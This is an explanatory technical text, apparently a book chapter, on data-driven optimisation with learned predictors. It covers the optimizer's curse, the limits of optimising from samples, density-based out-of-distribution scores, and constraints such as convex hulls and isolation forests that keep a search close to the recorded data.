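On the first task, random forests overstated up to a third of candidates, but their share of bad winners fell to zero as the screens grew. This is probably because a forest averages recorded outcomes, which pulls its predictions towards the middle. It therefore overstates mostly poor candidates, whose predictions are still too low to win. But a winner that performs as well as predicted may not be the best candidate available, because the forest may have understated better ones.

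The danger therefore depends on where the errors lie as well as how common they are. A random check measures only how common they are, so Ma and Zhao recommend testing the winners of simulated searches instead. On the first task, they also used the configuration recommended by a model trained only on the poorer half of the configurations, without any check. The model predicted a score of 0.43 for it, but the true score was 0.34. The prediction gap was 22 per cent of the full range of scores, and the shortfall was 38 per cent.

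### Accuracy, ranking and the quality of the choice

The shortfall can be written as a sum of three differences:

f(x⋆) − f(x̂) = [f(x⋆) − f̂(x⋆)] + [f̂(x⋆) − f̂(x̂)] + [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)].

The first difference is how far the predictor understates the outcome at the true best settings x⋆, and the last is the prediction gap. The middle one is never positive, because x̂ has the highest prediction, so the shortfall can never exceed the sum of the other two. In the earlier example, the predictor predicted a yield of 94 per cent at the recommended settings, the plant delivered 81, and the best settings would have delivered 88. If the predictor had predicted 86 at the best settings, the three differences would be 2, −8 and 13. They add up to the shortfall of 7 points, and the first and last add up to 15.

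So the quality of the choice depends on the errors at two settings, while R² averages the squared errors over all settings. A predictor with an R² close to 1 can therefore still lead to choosing the worst candidate, as in the earlier example with one wrong prediction among 10,000. Adding more correct predictions brings R² closer to 1 but leaves the choice just as bad.

Two predictors can have the same mean squared error but lead to very different choices. Suppose one of 10,000 candidates is worth 10, the rest are worth nothing, and we choose the candidate with the highest predicted value. If a predictor is off by 0.2 at every candidate, we still choose the best one. If another predictor is exact everywhere except at one worthless candidate, where it predicts 20, we choose that worthless candidate. Both predictors have a mean squared error of 0.04.

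An optimiser needs a predictor that ranks candidates correctly, and numerical accuracy helps only by keeping that order right. Ma and Zhao proved that a predictor's choice is within ε of the best in every possible set of candidates if and only if the predictor never reverses two candidates whose true values differ by more than ε. If it does reverse such a pair, it fails on the set that contains just those two. Conversely, if it ever picks a candidate more than ε worse than the best, it has ranked those two in the wrong order.

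A model ranks designs less reliably as the true differences between them get smaller. Lyu and colleagues proved that the ranking error is at most 4/γ² times the sum of two mean squared errors, one for near-optimal designs and one for the rest, where γ is the smallest true difference between the two groups. With mean squared errors of 0.01 in each group and a γ of 0.5, the ranking error is at most 32 per cent. With a γ of 0.1, the bound is 800 per cent, which is uninformative because the ranking error cannot exceed 100 per cent.

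Lyu and colleagues therefore train predictors to rank designs instead of predicting their values, and they prove a tighter error bound for this approach under certain conditions. Because the proof compares only upper bounds, it gives a reason to prefer ranking but doesn't show that ranking is always better. The average ranking error can also be low when the predictor makes one serious mistake, just as R² can be high. Suppose 500 of 10,000 candidates are near-optimal and the predictor ranks one poor candidate above them all. It has reversed only one in 9,500 of the pairs that match a near-optimal candidate with a worse one, but the optimiser still picks the poor candidate.

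Predicted values matter again once someone has to act on the recommendation. The scores from a predictor trained only to rank have no fixed scale, so a manager can't use them to judge whether the gain would cover the cost of a change, or whether the product would meet a specification.

In practice, R² still gives some indication of how good a predictor's choices will be. Across 432 fitted predictors, Ma and Zhao found rank correlations between R² and choice quality of 0.59 to 0.80 on the two configuration tasks, where 1 is perfect agreement, but only 0.33 to 0.38 on the neural-network designs. To test how much the position of the errors matters, they also planted overestimates in otherwise perfect predictions and corrected them one at a time until the predictor's choices met a set standard. This took 50 to 530 corrections when they started from the highest predictions, while 6,400 corrections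 in random order were not enough in any of the cases they tried.

### Functions that can be learned but not optimised from samples

Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015) proved in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* that even a cleverer method could not always find good settings, even from many records. They studied coverage functions, which measure how much of a population a chosen set of items covers. For example, a company might pick ten advertising sites to reach as many people as possible, counting each person once.

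No method that has only samples of a coverage function can guarantee any fixed percentage of the best possible coverage, even with unlimited computing time. As the number of items n grows, the share that a method can guarantee falls towards zero, at least as fast as roughly n^(−1/5). This is true even though a reasonable number of samples, however they are drawn, is enough to learn a predictor that is nearly right on most new samples from the same source. If the function is known, by contrast, a simple greedy method that keeps adding the item that helps most reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage.

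The proof hides the good items by putting a small share of all items into groups, only one of which is good. Items in the good group cover different people, while items within each bad group cover largely the same people. A small sample contains too few items from any one group for this overlap to show. A large sample contains enough, but it also contains many ungrouped items, which together cover everyone and so hide the overlap. The samples can reveal which items belong together, but identifying the good group would require a set with many items from one group and few ungrouped ones, which the samples almost never include.

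Balkanski and Singer (2017), in *Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples*, give an example that is easier to follow. Submodular functions have diminishing returns, so an item adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one. In the example, a machine has 10,000 switches, 100 of which are special. Its cost is 0.5 plus 0.5 times the share of switches that are on. But if all 100 special switches are on, the cost drops to 0.5 times the share of ordinary switches that are on. The lowest possible cost is therefore zero, when only the special switches are on.

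Suppose every record comes from setting each switch at random. The chance that a record has all 100 special switches on is less than one in 10³⁰, so a predictor that includes only the first rule is exact on every record and on practically every new one. The setting with the lowest predicted cost has everything off, and its predicted and true costs are both 0.5. There is no prediction gap, so a trial would confirm the prediction. The whole shortfall comes from the predictor's error at the best setting, which is the opposite of the optimizer's curse.

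A more elaborate version of this construction, again with masking items, works however the samples are drawn. It shows that for submodular functions with values between 0 and 1, no method using only the samples can guarantee a result appreciably closer than 0.5 to the minimum. Tossing a coin to choose between "everything on" and "everything off" comes within 0.5 on average without any data, so in the worst case the records barely improve the guarantee.

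The same problem arises even with convex functions, which have a single bowl-shaped valley and are the standard example of functions that are easy to optimise. Balkanski and Singer (2017), in *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function*, proved that the number of samples needed to get usefully close to the minimum can grow exponentially with the number of input variables, even when the function is learnable. They also proved strong lower bounds on the number of samples for convex functions that are well curved or that cannot change abruptly.

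All these results concern the worst function in a class, constructed so that the samples do not reveal its optimum. Few industrial processes are likely to behave like the machine with the special switches, where 99 of the 100 bring no benefit. But the theorems show that accuracy on past data alone cannot guarantee a good choice. Any guarantee needs a further assumption about the process, the records or the search.

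### Assumptions that make optimisation from data possible

One such assumption is that the inputs contribute almost independently. Balkanski and colleagues estimate each item's contribution as the average outcome of the samples with it minus the average outcome of the samples without it, then choose the items with the largest estimates. If the contributions add up, and each item appears in the samples independently of the others, the result gets arbitrarily close to the best possible outcome as the problem grows. The guarantee weakens as the items interfere more with one another. If an item can lose up to 20 per cent of its value when others are present, the method still guarantees about 64 per cent of the best outcome.

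A predictor need not be accurate everywhere, either. Balkanski and colleagues give the example of a set that is worth as much as its best member. The poor members do not affect the set's value, so their own values cannot be learned from samples of large sets, but it is still possible to find the best item.

More detailed records can also get around the impossibility result. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020) avoids it by assuming that each record shows which people the chosen items reached, not just how many. Engineers often have a similar option, since a log of temperatures and flows inside the process gives more information than the final yield alone.

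Rosenfeld, Balkanski and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Optimize Combinatorial Functions*, attribute the difficulty to a mismatch between the data, which come from one distribution, and the choice, which is judged against every possible option. When the choice is judged only against candidates drawn from the same distribution as the data, a class of functions can be optimised if and only if it can be learned. The predictor must still be very accurate, because it has to be right about all the candidates. For a 95 per cent chance of that with 1,000 candidates, its error rate can be no higher than about one in 19,500.

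*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, published in September 2026, places the condition on the search. It shows that a predictor can be wrong almost everywhere as long as it is accurate at the settings the optimiser evaluates on its way to the recommendation. A greedy search for the best 10 of 100 items, for example, evaluates 955 sets, while there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 items. The paper proves that accuracy along the path is enough for three kinds of problem:

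- greedy search for a set of limited size, where adding items never hurts and returns diminish at least approximately;
- local search, which adds or removes one item at a time, where returns diminish but adding items can hurt and the size is unlimited;
- gradient descent on a convex function, where the predicted slopes have to be accurate rather than the predicted values.

The guarantees weaken as errors build up from step to step. With exact values and strictly diminishing returns, greedy search for 10 items is guaranteed to reach at least 65 per cent of the best possible value. By the paper's formula, errors of up to 1 per cent along the path reduce this guarantee to 59 per cent, and errors of up to 5 per cent reduce it to 42 per cent. For 100 items, errors of up to 5 per cent reduce it to 9 per cent.

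The condition is also hard to check beforehand, because the path depends on the predictor. Refitting the model to correct an error at one setting can lead the optimiser through other settings that nobody has examined. The recommended setting lies on the path, so the condition assumes an accurate prediction where the predictor is most likely to make a setting look better than it is. An analyst who wants to rely on the theorem needs other evidence that the predictor is accurate there. The most readily available evidence is how closely the settings along the path resemble the records.

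## Density estimators as a measure of how familiar an input is

A density estimator, written p̂, gives each new input a score for how familiar it is. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) lists training-data density, ensemble disagreement and prediction intervals as signals that can keep an optimiser where its predictor is valid. Density is the only one of these that can be calculated without a predictor, which makes it easy to use but means it doesn't measure the predictor's error.

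### Kernel density estimates

A kernel density estimate places a small bump over each record and adds the bumps up. With one input,

p̂(x) = [K((x − x₁)/h) + … + K((x − xₙ)/h)] / (nh),

where K is usually the standard normal curve and the bandwidth h sets the width of the bumps. With several inputs, a bandwidth matrix takes the place of h and its determinant goes in the denominator.

Suppose five batches ran at 180, 182, 183, 185 and 195 degrees.

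| Temperature | Density with a bandwidth of 2 degrees | Density with a bandwidth of 5 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 184 | 0.100 | 0.059 |
| 190 | 0.0036 | 0.032 |
| 195 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 205 | 0.00000015 | 0.0022 |

Density is in probability per degree, so a density of 0.100 at 184 means that a one-degree interval around 184 has a probability of about 10 per cent. With the narrow bandwidth, 190 falls in a gap, and the density there is one-eleventh of the density at 195, although 190 passes the range and hull tests. With the wide bandwidth, 190 counts as more familiar than 195, where a batch ran.

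Analysts choose the bandwidth by testing which value gives left-out records the highest density, or by using a formula such as Scott's rule. For n records with d inputs, Scott's rule multiplies each input's standard deviation by n^(−1/(d+4)). With 1,000 records, this gives a bandwidth of 0.32 standard deviations for two inputs and 0.75 for twenty. The wider bumps with twenty inputs fill in most gaps in the data, so kernel estimates work best with few inputs. *How to Trust Learned Loop Amplitudes* (2026), a particle physics paper, uses Scott's rule but warns that the estimate can depend strongly on the choice of kernel and bandwidth.

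### Gaussian mixtures and normalising flows

A Gaussian mixture uses a few large bumps instead of one per record. Each is a normal distribution with its own weight w, mean μ and covariance matrix C:

p̂(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, C₁) + … + wₖN(x; μₖ, Cₖ).

The mixture ranks inputs exactly as Mahalanobis distance does when it has a single component. Two components let it describe the vessel that ran in two separate regimes. The analyst has to choose the number of components, and a regime with only a few records may not get its own component.

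A normalising flow is a neural network that learns a reversible function g, which moves the records around until they look like draws from a standard normal distribution. The density at x is then

p̂(x) = N(g(x)) × |det J(x)|,

where N is the standard normal density and J the matrix of g's derivatives at x. The determinant corrects for the way g stretches or squeezes the space around x. To keep g reversible, each layer typically leaves half the inputs unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. Flows can follow complicated shapes, but they need a lot of data.

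### Energy models

An energy model is a neural network that returns a single number E(x), the energy, which is low for familiar inputs. The corresponding density is

p̂(x) = e^(−E(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the total probability equal one. Calculating Z would require an integral over every possible input, but it is the same for all inputs, so E alone is enough to rank them.

*Degradation-Resistant Offline Optimization via Accumulative Risk Control* (Lu, Qian and colleagues, 2023) introduces ARCOO, an optimisation method built around such a model. Training lowers the average energy of the records and raises the average energy of a second set of inputs, which Lu and colleagues call high-risk. ARCOO generates these inputs by starting from the records and taking noisy steps in the direction in which the predicted outcome rises fastest, so they resemble the inputs that an unrestricted search would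 reach. The energy therefore depends on the predictor as well as on the records. Two inputs equally far from the data can have different energies if the predictor's slope leads towards only one of them.

During the search, ARCOO multiplies the predictor's slope by

R(x) = m × (E_Q − E(x)) / (E_Q − E_P),

where m is the initial step size, E_P the average energy of a batch of good records, and E_Q the average energy of the high-risk inputs generated from that batch. If E_P is 1 and E_Q is 5, the search takes full steps at an energy of 1, half steps at 3 and none at 5. Above 5 the formula turns negative and the search moves back. Across their test tasks, Lu and colleagues report an average improvement of 1.52 times over the best recorded design.

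In ARCOO, a high-risk input is one with a large prediction error, but nobody knows the true outcomes of the generated inputs, so this error can't be measured. The paper's theorem gives only an upper limit on the average over-prediction, and this limit rises as the generated inputs move away from the records. The error may be well below the limit, and ARCOO will slow the search even where the predictor extrapolates correctly.

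Two later methods build on ARCOO. In *Constrained Offline Black-Box Optimization via Risk Evaluation and Management*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2025) added a second energy, trained on recorded designs that broke a constraint, so that the search can distinguish familiar but forbidden designs from unfamiliar ones. In *Diversity-Driven Offline Multi-Objective Optimization via Nested Pareto Set Learning*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2026) used ARCOO's energy for problems with several objectives. They acknowledge that it separates familiar from unfamiliar designs only coarsely and still lacks formal guarantees of accuracy.

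### Setting a threshold

An analyst needs a threshold to accept or reject inputs, and usually derives it from a false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary inputs that the test will wrongly reject. With 1,000 records, the analyst could fit the estimator to 800 and score the other 200. For a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the analyst would set the threshold just above the ten lowest of those 200 scores.

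The scores have to come from held-out records because a density estimator gives inflated densities to the records it was fitted to. In the temperature example, the density of 0.040 at 195 degrees comes almost entirely from that record's own bump. An estimate fitted to the other four records gives 0.0000002. A threshold based on the inflated scores would be too high and would reject far more than 5 per cent of ordinary inputs. Plant records taken a minute apart are nearly identical, so holding out whole days or weeks is safer.

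The rate is also approximate. With 200 independent held-out records, the true rate for a nominal 5 per cent could easily be between 2 and 8 per cent, and setting a rate of 0.1 per cent would take thousands of records. The rate applies only to inputs that arise the way the records did. An optimiser's choice does not, because the optimiser compares many candidates and can end at one whose estimated density is too high.

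A false-alarm rate also doesn't show how many foreign inputs, meaning inputs from a different source, the test will catch. Measuring that requires examples of foreign inputs. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no test does better than chance against every foreign source. A score reduces each input to one number, and very different inputs can share that number. For the vessel whose temperature and pressure rise together, for example, all the inputs with a given density lie on an ellipse. A faulty controller might produce each density exactly as often as the records do, but always on the same side of the ellipse, and its scores would look ordinary. The analyst therefore has to decide which kinds of foreign input the test should catch.

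### Rare inputs and wrong predictions

The density score depends only on the recorded inputs, not on their outcomes or the predictor. In the tank example, the density at 8 minutes is the same whether the analyst uses the cubic, which is badly wrong there, or the tank equation, which is exactly right.

Errors do tend to be more common on rare inputs. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, fitted a density model to a classifier's features, the values the network computes internally from its input. They found that the classifier's mistakes tended to occur where this density was low. But a classifier can still be right about a particular low-density input or wrong about a high-density one.

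Suppose a plant has 10,000 hours of records, 100 of them at full load. If the outcomes of those 100 hours are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average outcome at full load can be estimated to within about 0.2 points. Yet a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate could reject all 100 hours, because they make up only 1 per cent of the data.

More records would not change this, because density measures a share of the data rather than an amount. After a million hours with the same mix, the plant would have 10,000 records at full load, but the density there would be the same. Multiplying p̂ by n gives the approximate number of records per unit of input space, which is a better guide to how well the data determine the outcome.

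A dense region can also have uncertain outcomes. Suppose two settings have 100 records each and the same density, but the standard deviation of outcomes is 1 point at the first and 20 points at the second. The records give the average outcome to within about 0.1 points at the first setting and 2 points at the second, and the outcome of a single batch at the second can easily differ from the prediction by 20 points.

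A density estimate can account for the predictor's errors by weighting the records. *How to Trust Learned Loop Amplitudes* centres a normal curve on each record, makes the curve larger where the predictor did badly, and draws new training points from the resulting density. This finds weak spots among familiar inputs but not beyond them, because the curves fall off so fast that the new points land only in regions that already have records.

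### Irrelevant inputs

A density score counts every input equally, including those that have no effect on the outcome, so ordinary variation in irrelevant inputs can hide an extreme value in one that matters. Suppose all the inputs are independent and normal, only one matters, and a new setting puts it 4 standard deviations from its mean. A deviation that large would occur about once in 16,000 records. The 95 per cent test always rejects this setting when it uses that input alone. With 19 irrelevant inputs added, each varying as usual, it rejects the setting 70 per cent of the time, and with 99 added, only about 24 per cent.

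Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured the same effect in image classifiers. They scored images by the Mahalanobis distance of their features, then kept only the directions that best separated the familiar images from a particular foreign set. This raised the probability that a foreign image scores as less familiar than a familiar one by more than 10 percentage points on average (random guessing gives 50 per cent). But the directions that helped with one foreign set made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing in advance which kind of foreign image to detect.

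Engineers often know from the process which inputs affect the outcome, which helps them choose which inputs to include in the density estimate. The records are less reliable for this, because an input that operators always held constant will appear to have no effect. If that input is left out, the density estimate won't show that a setting which changes it is unfamiliar.

### The choice of scale

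Changing the scale of an input can reverse the verdict on a setting. If u = g(x) is a new scale for x, the density on that scale is

p(u) = p(x) / |g′(x)|.

Converting an input from Celsius to Fahrenheit divides every density by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change. Taking an input's logarithm rescales densities by different amounts and can change their ranking. Suppose the natural logarithm of a plant's chemical dose, measured in grams per tonne, follows a standard normal distribution, so the median dose is 1 gram per tonne.

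| Dose (grams per tonne) | Density on the original scale | Density on the log scale | 95 per cent test, original scale | 95 per cent test, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.028 | Accept | Reject |
| 6 | 0.013 | 0.080 | Reject | Accept |

Nothing about the plant or the data has changed, and both tests use the exact density.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, showed that under mild conditions a reversible change of coordinates can make the density the same everywhere, so that no input has a lower density than any other. Another change of coordinates can rank the inputs by density in any order. If the inputs have two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

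They also constructed a picture in which almost every pixel is close to black and about one in a thousand is white. A viewer would see the white pixels as the outliers, but the test never flags white and instead flags one particular dark grey. White escapes because its possible shades fill a thousandth of the volume that the shades of black do, so the two have equal density.

Le Lan and Dinh conclude that density alone cannot define an outlier, even with unlimited data, and that the analyst has to add knowledge about the problem. For plant settings, a sensible rule is to choose scales on which equal steps have roughly equal effects on the outcome. If doubling the dose has about the same effect at 0.1 grams as at 3 grams, the log scale is better.

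### Foreign images with high densities

Refusing to predict at low-density inputs goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop, and neural density models seemed to make it practical for images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this approach can fail completely. They trained a flow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and used it to score photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where a lower score means higher density. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the average difference was about 3,300 bits per image, which means the flow gave the house numbers a density about 2^3,300 times higher.

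The same mistake occurred with two other kinds of density model and with other pairs of image collections. But a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to the CIFAR-10 photographs than to the house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this asymmetry partly to the lower variance of the house-number images, which lie near the middle of the CIFAR-10 data, where the density is high.

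Researchers disagree about whether the models or the method is to blame. Zhang and colleagues blame the models. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from CIFAR-10, even with unlimited samples, so its true density should be zero and a flow that gives it a high density has estimated badly. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that such image datasets are really separate, because the slightest random noise in the images makes every density positive. Their argument also applies to exact densities over only a few input variables, so an engineer can't dismiss it as a problem specific to images.

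Li and colleagues argue that foreign inputs should be detected by the probability that an input is foreign, rather than by its density among the records. That probability depends on the ratio between the input's density among foreign inputs and its density among the records. In one of their examples, the records follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and foreign inputs one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact density of the records scores a foreign input as less familiar than a recorded one 86 per cent of the time. A deliberately wrong model, with its mean far to the left, does so 92 per cent of the time, because its density falls as values rise, so only high values score as unfamiliar. In experiments on image features, detection of foreign images improved steadily as they made a Gaussian mixture fit the familiar data less well.

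### Typicality, likelihood ratios and learned features

An input can have a high density under a model and still be unlike typical draws from it. In a standard normal distribution with 100 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but about 97 per cent of draws lie between 8.5 and 11.5 units away because there is so little volume near the centre. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore reject inputs whose log density is too far above or below the average, and they set the threshold by resampling held-out data. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* likewise explains how a region near a thin surface in the input space can have a very high density but contain hardly any probability.

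The typicality test caught several of the foreign collections that plain density had missed, but its success on the same pair of collections varied drastically between density models. Much of its power comes from averaging over a batch of inputs, so it is less suited to judging a recommendation, which is a single input. Both Zhang et al. and Li et al. object that the choice of a typical set is arbitrary. The test can also be misleading for plant settings, because a setting with every variable at its average would fail when there are many variables, even though a predictor of a smooth process is likely to do well there.

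A second reply is to divide the density by that of a background model of what unfamiliar inputs might look like. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) found that general background statistics strongly affect the raw density of genetic sequences, and that dividing them out made unfamiliar bacteria much easier to spot. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend the ratio as a principled method rather than a patch. The ratio also solves the problem of scale, because rescaling the inputs multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

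The background is hard to choose. Plain density amounts to a ratio with a uniform background. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) proved that it is the best possible score when foreign inputs are uniform on the chosen scale. Choosing between grams and logarithms in the dosing example is therefore a guess about which strange doses are likely. An optimiser's recommendations are far from uniform because they gather where the predicted value is high. The inputs that the search visits would be a better background for judging them, and ARCOO's high-risk inputs approximate these.

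The third reply is to estimate density on learned features instead of raw pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) confirmed that a modern diffusion model working on pixels still assigns higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. On features from DINOv2, a strong pretrained network, the same approach scored a foreign image as less familiar than a familiar one 93 per cent of the time, about as often as the best competing methods. On features from a different network, MAE, the figure was 64 per cent, and the competing methods did little better. The choice of features therefore mattered much more than the scoring method. Even with DINOv2, a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images also accepted about a third of the foreign ones.

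Features learned for one task can discard the information that makes an input unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, and Mahalanobis distance on its features detected the dogs barely better than chance, at 54 per cent. A plant predictor trained only when the cooling water was cold could fail in the same way, because its features need not respond to water temperature. A density on those features would then rate a day with warm water as familiar, while a density on the measured inputs would flag it.

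## Restricting the optimiser to inputs that resemble the data

An analyst can apply a test of resemblance after the search, to accept or reject the recommendation, or build it into the search as a constraint that keeps the optimiser inside a validity domain. An example with one setting, from Zhu and Burer, shows the difference. The true cost is (x − 1.75)², and there are noise-free records at settings of 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3. Least squares gives the straight line

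f̂(x) = 0.5x − 0.406.

The predicted cost falls as x falls, so an optimiser free to choose any setting from 0 to 4 returns x = 0. The line predicts a cost of −0.41 there, but the true cost is 3.06. The hull of the records runs from 1 to 3, so an analyst who checks afterwards rejects x = 0 and has no other setting to recommend. Constraining the optimiser to the hull gives x = 1 instead, where the predicted cost is 0.09 and the true cost is 0.56.

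### Checking afterwards or during the search

Checking the optimum against the data after the search is simpler than constraining the search, because the check works with any search program and needs only one calculation. If the candidates form a finite list, the analyst can go down the ranking until one passes, which gives the same answer as a constraint. With continuous settings this rarely helps, because the next-best settings are very close to the best one and fail for the same reason.

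Constrained optimisation always gives an answer if any allowed setting satisfies the constraint, but the answer tends to lie on the boundary, as x = 1 does. Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, point out that optimal solutions are often at the extremes of the permitted region. The exact position of the boundary therefore matters a great deal, and if the domain extends too far in one corner, the search will be drawn there. Every recommendation also satisfies the constraint by construction, so satisfying it is no longer evidence in the recommendation's favour, and the analyst needs some other check.

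When the context varies, the designer must also decide which conditions the constraint covers. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* optimises a shape together with the manoeuvres it will perform, and each new shape leads to different manoeuvres. The method requires inputs to resemble the data only along the current best manoeuvres. Applying the constraint to all possible conditions would rule out good shapes because of conditions they never meet, while a list fixed beforehand could miss some that they do meet. The constraint adds almost no computation because the search already runs the predictor along those manoeuvres.

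### Earlier limits of this kind

Such limits are older than most machine learning. In ridge analysis, which Arthur Hoerl introduced in 1959, the analyst fits a quadratic surface to a set of experiments and finds the best predicted outcome at each distance from their centre. A plot of that outcome against distance shows how much of the predicted gain depends on going beyond the experiments.

Pierre Courrieu proposed the convex hull as a validity domain for neural networks in 1994. Political scientists faced the same problem when they used fitted models to answer "what if" questions about wars and governments. In 2006 Gary King and Langche Zeng proved that answers further from the data can depend more on the choice of model, and recommended checking whether the hypothetical case lies in the convex hull of the real cases. A linear program can check this without computing the hull, by searching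 for weights that make the hypothetical case a weighted average of the real ones.

Chemists often use leverage to define the applicability domains of their regression models. Leverage measures how strongly a point at a given position would pull the fitted line towards itself. For a linear model with an intercept, it equals 1/n + D²/(n − 1), where D is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the n records, so a limit on leverage is equivalent to a limit on D. Chemists mostly used the domain to decide whether to believe a prediction for a given molecule, but by 2007 process engineers were including the hull of the data as a constraint in the optimisation.

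Some papers call a validity domain a "trust region". In nonlinear optimisation, the term has an older meaning: the region around the search's current position where a local model is close enough to the original problem. The search there can evaluate the original problem again and redraw the region, which is impossible with a fixed set of records. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) combines the two ideas by centring a Mahalanobis ellipsoid on the current position and taking its shape from the local data.

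### How the constraints work

The box needs only two inequalities per setting, but it ignores correlations.

To impose the convex hull, the optimiser must choose a weight for each record as well as the settings, so that the settings are a weighted average of the records:

x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ.

Any linear relation that holds in every record also holds for a recommendation inside the hull. Maragno and colleagues used this when they optimised chemotherapy for stomach cancer from the results of clinical trials. Their model has a yes-or-no variable for each of 28 drugs, plus variables for the doses. An average of zeros and ones equals 0 or 1 only if all the records in it agree. The hull therefore allows only drug combinations that some trial used, and sets the dose of every unused drug to zero. They left the context out of the hull because it included the year of the study, which would have put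 every future trial outside.

The equations are linear, but a large dataset adds many weights, which can slow the search. In another problem, Maragno and colleagues had 121,589 simulated food baskets. With a boosted-tree predictor, restricting the search to the hull lengthened it from half a second to a minute on average. They then divided the baskets into 50 clusters and searched the hull of each in parallel, which cut the time by 89 per cent and raised the cost of the chosen basket by less than 0.25 per cent on average. Separate hulls also exclude the empty space between clusters.

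An enlarged hull adds all points within a distance ε of the ordinary hull. This allows a little extrapolation in every direction, and the analyst sets the amount by choosing ε.

A one-class support vector machine draws a curved boundary around the records. It accepts a setting x if

α₁exp(−γ‖x₁ − x‖²) + … + αₙexp(−γ‖xₙ − x‖²) ≥ ρ,

where training chooses the weights α and the threshold ρ. This resembles a kernel density estimate with a threshold, except that most of the weights are zero. Only records on or outside the boundary keep a positive weight. A separate parameter caps the share of records left outside, so a few outliers need not stretch the domain. A larger γ has the same effect as a smaller bandwidth.

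An isolation forest consists of trees that split the records at random thresholds. Unusual records tend to end up alone after only a few splits. With the earlier five batches, at 180, 182, 183, 185 and 195 degrees, a tree makes its first split at a random point between 180 and 195. This split isolates the batch at 195 two times in three and the batch at 180 about one time in eight, but never the batch at 183. Shi and colleagues reject a setting if any tree places it in a leaf within a fixed number of splits. With a limit of one split and enough trees, only settings between 182 and 185 would pass, so this rule can exclude the edges of the data as well as the gaps. Like a regression tree, an isolation tree gives constant output beyond each end of the recorded range, so it would treat 500 degrees like 195. The optimiser therefore also needs a box that keeps each setting within its recorded range.

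The nearest-neighbour constraint limits the average distance from a setting to its K closest records. With K = 1 and a limit of 2 degrees, the constraint allows 178 to 187 and 193 to 197 degrees, given the five batches. Shi and colleagues used K = 1 and kept only the 10% of records with the best outcomes, so their version also steers the search towards settings that had worked well.

They tested two further limits. One restricts Mahalanobis distance, which engineers at a cement kiln have used as a penalty instead of a hard limit. The other uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the records vary most, then limits how far a setting may move in the remaining directions. Their version limited movement in only one direction, so the search could go far in all the others.

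### A hull that includes outcomes

Zhu and Burer add the outcome to each record before they take the hull. In their example, the four records become the points (1, 0.5625), (1.75, 0), (2.25, 0.25) and (3, 1.5625), and their hull is a quadrilateral. The optimiser may choose x only if the point (x, f̂(x)) lies inside the hull, so a setting between two records must also have a prediction consistent with their outcomes.

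The fitted line enters the quadrilateral through the edge between the first two points, where

0.5x − 0.406 = 0.5625 − 0.75(x − 1).

This gives x = 1.375, where the predicted cost is 0.28 and the true cost 0.14.

| Limit on the search | Recommended x | Predicted cost | True cost | Size of the prediction gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 | −0.41 | 3.06 | 3.47 |
| Hull | 1 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
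| Extended hull | 1.375 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The extended hull gives the smallest gap and the best choice of the three. The ordinary hull is better only at estimating the lowest attainable cost, which is zero. The record at 1.75 already had zero cost, so repeating that setting would have beaten all three recommendations. No constraint on the inputs can make a straight line represent a cost that falls and then rises.

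As with a random forest, any prediction the extended hull accepts is a weighted average of recorded outcomes, so the predicted cost cannot be lower than the lowest on record. The limit is looser if the hull contains an intermediate quantity, such as demand, from which the optimiser calculates profit. Noise is another weakness, because the lowest recorded cost may be partly luck. Zhu and Burer found that increasing the noise affected the extended hull slightly more than the other constraints.

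### Two large comparisons

Shi and colleagues compared the constraints on seven mathematical test functions with known minima. For each function, they generated ten datasets of 1,000 records and fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network to each dataset, which gave 210 problems. Their baseline search had no added constraint, but it could only choose settings within the scaled range of the data, so in effect it used the box constraint.

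| Constraint | Average cut in the prediction gap (%) | Average cut in the shortfall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 81.6 | 73.0 |
| One-class support vector machine | 75.2 | 62.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 62.5 | 58.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 52.4 | 46.2 |
| Convex hull | 49.9 | 43.9 |
| Principal components | 23.3 | 21.3 |

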